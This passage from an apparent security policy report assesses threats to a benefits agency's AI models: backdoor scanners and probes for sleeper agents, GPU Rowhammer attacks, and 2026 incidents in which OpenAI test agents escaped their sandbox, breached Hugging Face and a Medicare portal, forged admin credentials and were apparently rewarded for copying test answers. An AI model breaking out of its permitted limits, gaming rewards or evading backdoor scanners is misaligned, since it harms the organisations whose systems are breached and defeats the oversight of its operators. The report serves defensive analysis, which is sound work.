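1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its poisoned training examples.
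2. It searches these outputs for strings of text that keep recurring.
3. It tries each string as a possible trigger. With a real one, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become less varied.

Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, so the scanner can succeed by reconstructing only part of a trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

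Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026). In a harder test, it recovered a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloadable models had one and the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about 9 backdoored models and 50 clean ones. An agency with several models to choose from could reject all 59, but one that had already built a service on a flagged model would face a harder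 decision.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner cannot check a model available only through an interface and may miss some types of backdoor. The company has tested the scanner only on language models, so the benefits agency cannot rely on it to check the fraud model. An attacker could also evade the scanner by training a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger, one of the methods listed in *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

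Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. Since it labelled no model as clean, an agency could use it to decide which model to investigate first but not which to accept. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good clue to the trigger.

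Some tools monitor a model while it is in use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher score than one that doesn't more than 99% of the time. Anthropic built the backdoors itself, and they may be easier to detect than an attacker's. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with its usual ones, which requires no change to the model. The paper describes the method as ready for production, but it reports tests on only one backdoored model and leaves larger tests to future work.

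| Tool | What it examines | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | Model files | 36 of 41 models (88%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Scanner by Tanveer | Model files | 4 of 5 models, with the fifth "suspicious" | All 17 clean models "suspicious" |
| Anthropic's probes | Internal activity during use | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the chosen threshold |
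| Semantic drift analysis | Answers during use | 92.5% of answers classified correctly | None |

### Degradation by flipping a single bit

An attacker can ruin a model without a trigger or any knowledge of machine learning. Computer memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly and quickly can make neighbouring rows leak charge until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have long studied it in ordinary memory.

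Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to use Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker was another customer with ordinary permissions, whose programs took turns with the victim's on the same card. The team found eight bits it could flip and arranged for the victim's model to occupy the memory containing one of them.

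One flipped bit was enough to destroy each of five image-recognition models:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |
| Average | 71.26% | 0.08% |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. In each attempt, the bit was in a different weight. Eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

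The effect of flipping a bit depends heavily on its position within the number. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, some of which record its scale, like the power of ten in scientific notation. If the fraud model stored its weight of 0.75 for "changed bank account last month" this way, flipping the top scale bit would multiply the weight by 65,536, to 49,152, while flipping the least significant bit would change it by less than 0.001. Lin and colleagues likewise found that two of the flips they tried had almost no effect on accuracy.

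In a deep network, one enormous number can spread through later layers and spoil every answer. In the fraud model, it would affect only claims with a recent change of bank account, which would all go to an investigator. Test claims would reveal the fault only if they included someone who had changed accounts, so the agency should make sure that its tests exercise all thirty weights. A model this small doesn't need a graphics processor, so the investigators' assistant is more likely to be affected.

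A signature check at startup would miss the flipped bit, but running a few dozen stored test cases every hour would reveal damage this severe. Reloading the model would repair it until the next attack.

The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit in each small block. The researchers had it switched off. On the A6000 it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%, which is a small loss for a benefits agency. The attack failed on the two other cards they tested, one of them a data-centre model with a different type of memory.

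### From silent errors to crashes

Error correction gives less protection than it first seemed to. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a stronger attack that flipped about 7,000 times as many bits per gigabyte on the A6000. With so many flips, two sometimes land in the same block. Error correction can detect a double error but cannot repair it, so the card stops every program and needs a reset.

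With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 such crashes and one silent error in four sections of the card's memory. Error correction therefore mostly turned hidden degradation into obvious failure. That is usually better for an agency, since investigators can work by hand for an hour but may not notice that a model has been wrong for a month. But after about four days of preparation, the researchers also used these errors to take full control of the host computer, which would let an attacker rewrite any weights on it.

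The attack caused about one crash an hour. Given a published average of 0.3 hours to reset a cloud machine, a persistent attacker could keep the machine out of service for an estimated 22.7% of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day. This figure was calculated, not measured on a working service. The attacker must be able to run programs on the same card, which an agency can prevent by not sharing its hardware. Newer server cards can confine a crash to the program that caused it.

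The attack took less than 18 hours to cause nine unrepairable errors in one section of the card, enough to make the card report itself as defective. The agency might then replace a card whose only fault was its vulnerability to the attack.

The 0.3 hours covers restarting a machine whose files are intact. If the attacker had also deleted the weights, the agency would have to restore them from a backup. At one gigabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 2 hours and 13 minutes, while copying the fraud model's 120 bytes would be almost instant. Any check that the backup was sound would add to these times.

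An attacker can also slow a system down through its normal inputs. The fraud model does the same thirty multiplications for every claim, so no single claim can slow it down, but the assistant does more work the more it reads and writes. If hidden text in a claimant's letter made it write 10,000 tokens instead of the usual 200, that summary would be 50 times the usual length. A limit of 500 tokens would reduce this to 2.5 times, but would also cut short a few legitimate summaries. The agency can set such a limit itself, even for a rented model, if the interface allows it.

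### What the agency can detect and what only the supplier can

The way an agency gets its AI determines which of these checks it can run.

| Harm | Built in-house | Adapted from open weights | Rented through an interface | Embedded in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the approved weights | Agency, by checking the signature | Agency, by comparing the file with the developer's original | Supplier | Supplier, unless the agency can read the file |
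| The developer planted a backdoor | Agency, by retraining a small model independently | Agency, for some known types | Supplier, if it is honest | Supplier, if it is honest |
| A flipped bit ruins accuracy | Agency | Agency | Agency sees the errors, supplier finds the cause | Agency sees the errors, supplier finds the cause |
| An attack crashes the system | Agency | Agency | Agency sees the outage, supplier finds the cause | Agency sees the outage, supplier finds the cause |

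An agency can detect obvious failures under any arrangement, even if it rents the assistant. It can send the same fifty questions every morning and notice when the answers get worse. But it depends on the supplier's records to learn whether the supplier changed the model, an attacker corrupted the memory or a setting was changed by accident.

Renting a model puts an agency at the greatest disadvantage against backdoors. The query-only proof applies directly, so no efficient set of questions is sure to reveal one. The supplier can inspect the weights, but it may have planted the backdoor itself. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring the supplier to let an independent laboratory examine the files. The laboratory could find a signature-checking circuit or run Microsoft's scanner, but it would have to trust that the supplier had handed over the same model the agency uses.

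Open weights give the agency much better access, but scanners still miss some backdoors, and comparing the model with the developer's original won't reveal any that the developer planted.

Building a model in-house removes the risk of tampering by an outside supplier, but not by the agency's own staff. A second employee can repeat the training of the thirty-weight fraud model, using random numbers that the employee who first trained it did not choose. This is a stronger check than any of the scanners for everything except poisoned data.

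### What inspection can establish

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the signer was honest. A behavioural test shows only how a model handles inputs like those in the test. If the agency's network handles 3,000 randomly chosen claims correctly, the agency can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 claims of that kind (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). More testing would tighten this estimate for honest claims but would not reduce the risk from claims with a secret signature.

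To rule out a dishonest supplier, the agency would need evidence of how the supplier trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods for a supplier to prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The agency would have to supply the random numbers used in training, or make sure that the supplier could not choose them, because a supplier could use them to plant the best-hidden backdoors. Producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training. This approach also suits an agency that knows exactly how it wants its model trained and only needs to rent the machines, but most agencies go to a supplier because they don't know how to train the model.

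## What incidents and audits show about practice

The best-documented AI-related break-ins of 2026 involved stolen credentials, flaws in ordinary software and files that run code. None depended on poisoned examples or a cryptographic backdoor. In two of them, an AI agent that its developer was running broke into ordinary servers.

### Malicious files and compromised packages

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download and almost anyone can upload. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, dates two attacks there to 10 May 2026. Both used pickle, one of the older file formats that can run hidden code. The code first reaches the computer of the engineer who downloads the file, and could then cause any of the four harms or steal data.

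The same vendor lists a flaw in Hugging Face's robotics software, made public on 29 April, that let outsiders run code on a user's machine. It also lists a 14 May attack on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, through a compromised set of software packages called TanStack. OpenAI said the intruder reached a "limited subset" of its source code. The 2022 Act does not list theft, which includes reading source code, but an intruder who can also edit the code can change how a model is trained.

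Tech Jack Solutions says AI developers consistently skip three safeguards it recommends: monitoring outside packages, loading weights only from a format that holds no code, and pinning each package to a known hash. A pinned hash, like a signature on a weights file, detects later changes but won't reveal that a package was already malicious when the agency approved it.

An attacker can gain access to model weights by impersonating an organization, without using a malicious file. In one demonstration, a researcher registered an account on Hugging Face under a company's name. Employees took it for the official account, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read or overwrite.

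### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could find and exploit software flaws. It had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards for the test (Nextgov/FCW, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and then searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test answers (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026).

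Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. The dataset made the company's data-processing system run the agents' commands in two ways, by abusing a loader that accepts code along with the data and a template in a configuration file. The agents then collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

No model learned anything from the dataset, so the attack was not data poisoning. A filter that checks for false labels or strange sentences would have missed it. Refusing datasets that carry their own code would have blocked one of the attack's two paths.

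The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. Misuse fits best of the four harms, since the agents used the servers for a purpose that Hugging Face had never allowed, though much of the rest of what they did was theft.

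Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and described its own published software as "verified clean". Finding no evidence of tampering gives weaker assurance than verifying each file, so an agency that downloaded a model that week had good reason to compare its hash with one the developer had published elsewhere.

The companies' first accounts of the entry differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The accounts may cover different stages of the same attack, but someone compiling statistics would have recorded a credential theft from OpenAI's statement and an attack through data from Hugging Face's.

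#### Inside OpenAI

The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios reports that in a separate test, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Exposed signing keys are also a risk for any agency that relies on signed models. If the benefits agency left its model-signing key where an intruder could find it, the intruder could sign an altered weights file and the server would load it.

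OpenAI had several warnings. About a month before 27 June, a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI's investigation also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one task, an agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. Rewarding the copy was the same kind of error as marking a fraudulent claim honest. This is the closest that any of these incidents came to poisoned training data, although nobody had tampered with the data.

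### What experts concluded about federal systems

Former officials and security specialists interviewed by Nextgov/FCW at two conferences in August saw little reason to think a federal agency would have fared better. Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast said a contractor's staff may use both its federal and its commercial systems, so an intruder in one could eventually reach the other. Michael Leland of Island thought civilian agencies outside national security were especially exposed because they have less infrastructure and talent and have not spent years building containment.

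The breach of Hugging Face began with authorised security testing that went wrong. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggested that a federal incident could begin the same way.

Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10", a guess with no timeframe. She and most of the others interviewed work for companies that sell or fund security products. Their technical judgement was less alarming, and more convincing because it does less to promote new products. They largely agreed that the agents had used familiar techniques, only faster and more persistently, and that existing security practices still apply. Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security added that telling an agent not to do something is not enough, and that separate controls should make the action technically impossible.

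MeriTalk reports that Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, thinks the government should not buy from companies whose defences cannot keep pace with AI attackers. Faster defences would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the monitoring tool raised the alarm almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but people decided to carry on.

Weeks after the breach, federal agencies gained access to the GPT-5.6 models, one of which had taken part in it. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that the models came through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorised. Agencies did not receive the system that attacked Hugging Face. That system relied mainly on an internal research model and was being tested with reduced safeguards. But the case shows that a service's authorisation can extend to new models. The same problem arises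 when a fraud model changes every week after an official has approved it.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

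The agent found that it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

The main harm was misuse, though the test file was also a trivial unauthorised alteration. The portal publishes statistics, and the case did not involve a government AI model. If the benefits agency ran its fraud model on a server with the same flaw, an agent that could write a test file might also be able to overwrite the 120-byte weights file, unless the server's permissions prevented it. A signature check would catch the change the next time the server started.

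The two breaches came to light in very different ways. Fortune (2026) dates the main part of the Hugging Face attack from 8 July, while Forlini's timeline begins on 9 July.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Components reached | Data-processing system, servers, code, internal datasets, credentials | A website's program files and settings |
| Harm | Misuse and theft | Misuse, and one added test file |
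| Intrusion began | 8 or 9 July | 19 June |
| Target learned of it | About a week later, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | Around 18–19 July | By 12 August |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, and of OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts detected the agents. Services Australia did not know about the intrusion for 84 days, and learned of it only because OpenAI wrote to the agency.

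The public waited 97 days to learn of the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it in its own records and another 29 to email the Australian government, which took 14 more to tell the public. OpenAI had to search billions of agent runs, which helps to explain the time it took to find the incident but not the time it took to send the email. It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

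*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox, and ordered an urgent review. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

American reporting rules would not have shortened the longest delay. FISMA's seven-day deadline for telling Congress starts only once the agency itself has reason to believe a major incident has happened. A 72-hour reporting term in a contract would not have applied either, because the agent was working for OpenAI's researchers, not for Services Australia.

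### Attempts that left traces in public archives

Outside researchers found further attempts in records kept by public services that scan or archive web pages, because some agents had sent their requests through those services. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of two such collections found a failed attempt to hack the US Department of Education's civil rights data site and another against Canada's national library and archives.

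The researchers also found agents probing sites of the White House, the Department of Defense, other federal agencies and five states, sometimes in violation of the sites' usage policies. This activity could not all be clearly attributed to OpenAI, and the researchers identified no case of an agent reaching non-public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the Department of Education also found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI separately disclosed that its agents had accessed public data on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites.

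This is useful evidence that agents probe government sites, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how often they succeed. An agent that connected to a site directly would leave no record in either archive, so someone would have to check the agency's own logs to find the connection.

### Rare, unnoticed or unreported

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of poisoned training data or altered weights in a government AI system. Such tampering may be rare, or it may happen without anyone noticing or reporting it.

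There are good reasons to expect tampering with models to be rare. The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases got what they were looking for, or came close, without altering a model. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an even simpler attack from February 2026 in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). A low-skilled attacker reportedly used stolen credentials and commercial AI services to compromise devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. As Smith and Ingram argued, someone who can get in this way has little need to design a backdoor.

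But the incidents also suggest that tampering could easily go unnoticed. The attack on Hugging Face produced more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company's monitoring flagged it by connecting them. A corrupt investigator who used a valid password to mark 30 frauds as honest would leave only 30 ordinary-looking database entries. Even with complete records, OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done to the Medicare portal.

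A year with no discovered incidents is reassuring about deleted files and ruined accuracy, which people notice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether models contain backdoors with rare triggers. Suppose ten of 1,000 government models contained a backdoor. If each backdoor had a 50% chance of being discovered within a year, the chance of discovering none would be about one in 1,000 (0.5^10). If each had a 1% chance, the chance of discovering none would be about 90% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

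Incomplete reporting further reduces the number of known incidents. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the public knew about the Hugging Face breach only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no current policy on frontier AI risks would have required them to tell even the government. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and that the company declined to disclose it.

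Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. OpenAI told the Associated Press that notifying an organisation of unexpected model behaviour does not mean a security incident occurred. If each supplier decides what counts, two suppliers could report very different numbers for the same behaviour. The House draft on incident reporting would reduce this problem for the Department of Defense, since it would count near misses and losses of reliability that involve no attacker.

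Sabotage that ruins a model outright is probably rare, because users would complain if it happened. Narrow backdoors and small amounts of poisoned data may be rare or may be going undetected, and nobody can tell which without first measuring how much tampering the existing checks would catch.

### What auditors have examined

Audits should be less dependent on luck, because auditors choose what to look at. So far, GAO has mostly looked at documents.

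GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 current AI requirements that apply across the federal government or affect all of it. GAO staff read five laws (including the 2022 Act), six executive orders and three guidance documents, and interviewed officials. OMB, which issues much of the guidance, declined to meet with them. The review set out to describe the requirements and the bodies that oversee them, not to test whether agencies comply.

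Its summary of agencies' duties includes keeping an inventory of AI uses, having a chief AI officer, publishing a strategy and following the guidance on contracts. The entry closest to the security duty is following standards for the "use, promotion, and protection of AI". The summary does not mention model weights or training data.

The same document follows up on a December 2023 audit in which GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations, and the other 16 had carried out none. The four included an inventory of federal staff rotation programmes that could help spread AI expertise and the Department of Transportation's plan for following OMB guidance, neither of which shows that agencies protect their model weights.

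The 2023 audit found that agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that some of the inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. If the benefits agency left its fraud model off the inventory, its security staff might also leave the model's weights file off the list of items protected under control SI-7.

#### The 2026 technology assessment

GAO's November 2026 assessment covers how attackers and defenders use AI, and addresses the protection of AI systems only indirectly. GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. It found that AI makes attacks faster and larger, and also helps defenders find flaws and analyse network traffic.

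The experts reported that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating generative AI's abilities in attack or defence. An auditor testing an AI security product would therefore have no agreed standard to apply. Several experts also named fragmented regulation and too little data sharing as key challenges.

GAO offered 16 policy options instead of recommendations. Agencies do not have to adopt them, so there is no count of how many they have carried out. Several closely match the 2022 Act's concerns. One is to keep a predictable fallback, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, for critical security work in case an AI system fails. The benefits agency could do the same for claims by sending every claim with a recent change of bank account to an investigator while the fraud model is down. Another is to validate the output of AI security tools during deployment as well as before it, which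 would catch some kinds of degradation.

#### Purchasing and privacy

GAO found that four agencies, including the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. The missing lessons include contract terms on testing and data rights. So if one office negotiated the right to inspect a supplier's training records, another might not hear of it and could sign a weaker contract.

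Officials also told GAO that they buy AI as a continuing service, and that their difficulties include data protection, early testing and continuous evaluation. An agency that buys only a model's outputs has no weights for an auditor to examine.

A panel that GAO convened for a privacy review (2026) warned that AI can reveal sensitive information from raw datasets and that agencies lack the technology to deploy AI with suitable protections. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Neither finding establishes whether anyone could alter an agency's model without permission.

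#### Testing protection directly

GAO's methods in the 2025 review and the 2026 assessment could not have shown whether an agency's weights or training data were safe. An auditor can learn from a policy that an agency requires signatures, but must test the server to find out whether it enforces them.

Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, are better placed to run such tests. Under FISMA, they or outside auditors evaluate each agency's security every year and test a representative subset of its systems, but the law does not require that subset to include an AI system. The 2022 Act required Homeland Security's Inspector General only to identify the training and investment needed to audit AI. The Department of Defense's review, due to Congress on 31 August 2026, has a more useful brief because it must assess how well security practices work, not just whether they exist.

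For the benefits agency, an inspector could run three tests in about a week:

1. Change one bit in a copy of the weights file and try to load it on a test server.
2. Mark 20 frauds as honest in a copy of the old claims, and count how many the agency's data checks find.
3. Pick ten past decisions and ask which version of the model, settings and policy manual produced each one.

The second test would give the agency a detection rate, which the argument about rarity lacks. A clean record of past screening would be weak evidence of clean data if the checks found only one of the 20 false verdicts, but strong evidence if they found 19, at least for ruling out tampering this crude.

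The inspector could run only part of the third test on a rented model, and only if the supplier identified its versions. The suspension of outside assessments for defence contractors makes this kind of access harder to get, because more suppliers now assess themselves.

### Where the evidence agrees

Evidence from incidents and experiments is most consistent about the danger of files that run code. Researchers warned about them, attackers used them on a public site, and Hugging Face's own systems ran code that arrived with a dataset. The remedy also takes little effort, so agencies have little justification for still accepting such files.

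The laboratory research and the Hugging Face breach also both support strict limits on access. In the laboratory, an attacker who can write to a model's weights can plant a backdoor in minutes. In the breach, the agents used credentials to move from one machine to many. Limiting what each credential can reach would have helped in both settings, and it does not require understanding the model.

Published research and the Hugging Face incident differ on how often attacks work. Researchers usually report a success rate after giving the attacker access inside the system, while the agents at Hugging Face had to find their own way in and failed at most of what they tried. An attacker that fails most of the time can still succeed if it can make thousands of attempts over a weekend.

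The experiments also cover only cases where someone wants the model to misbehave. OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for test answers in one case and spending figures in the other, and the company's training may have rewarded such break-ins by mistake. A security plan that starts by listing enemies would have left out OpenAI, which caused both breaches.

The audits and the experiments both show a lack of dependable tests, but they measure quite different things. An agency could carry out every recommendation GAO made to it and still run a model with a backdoor.
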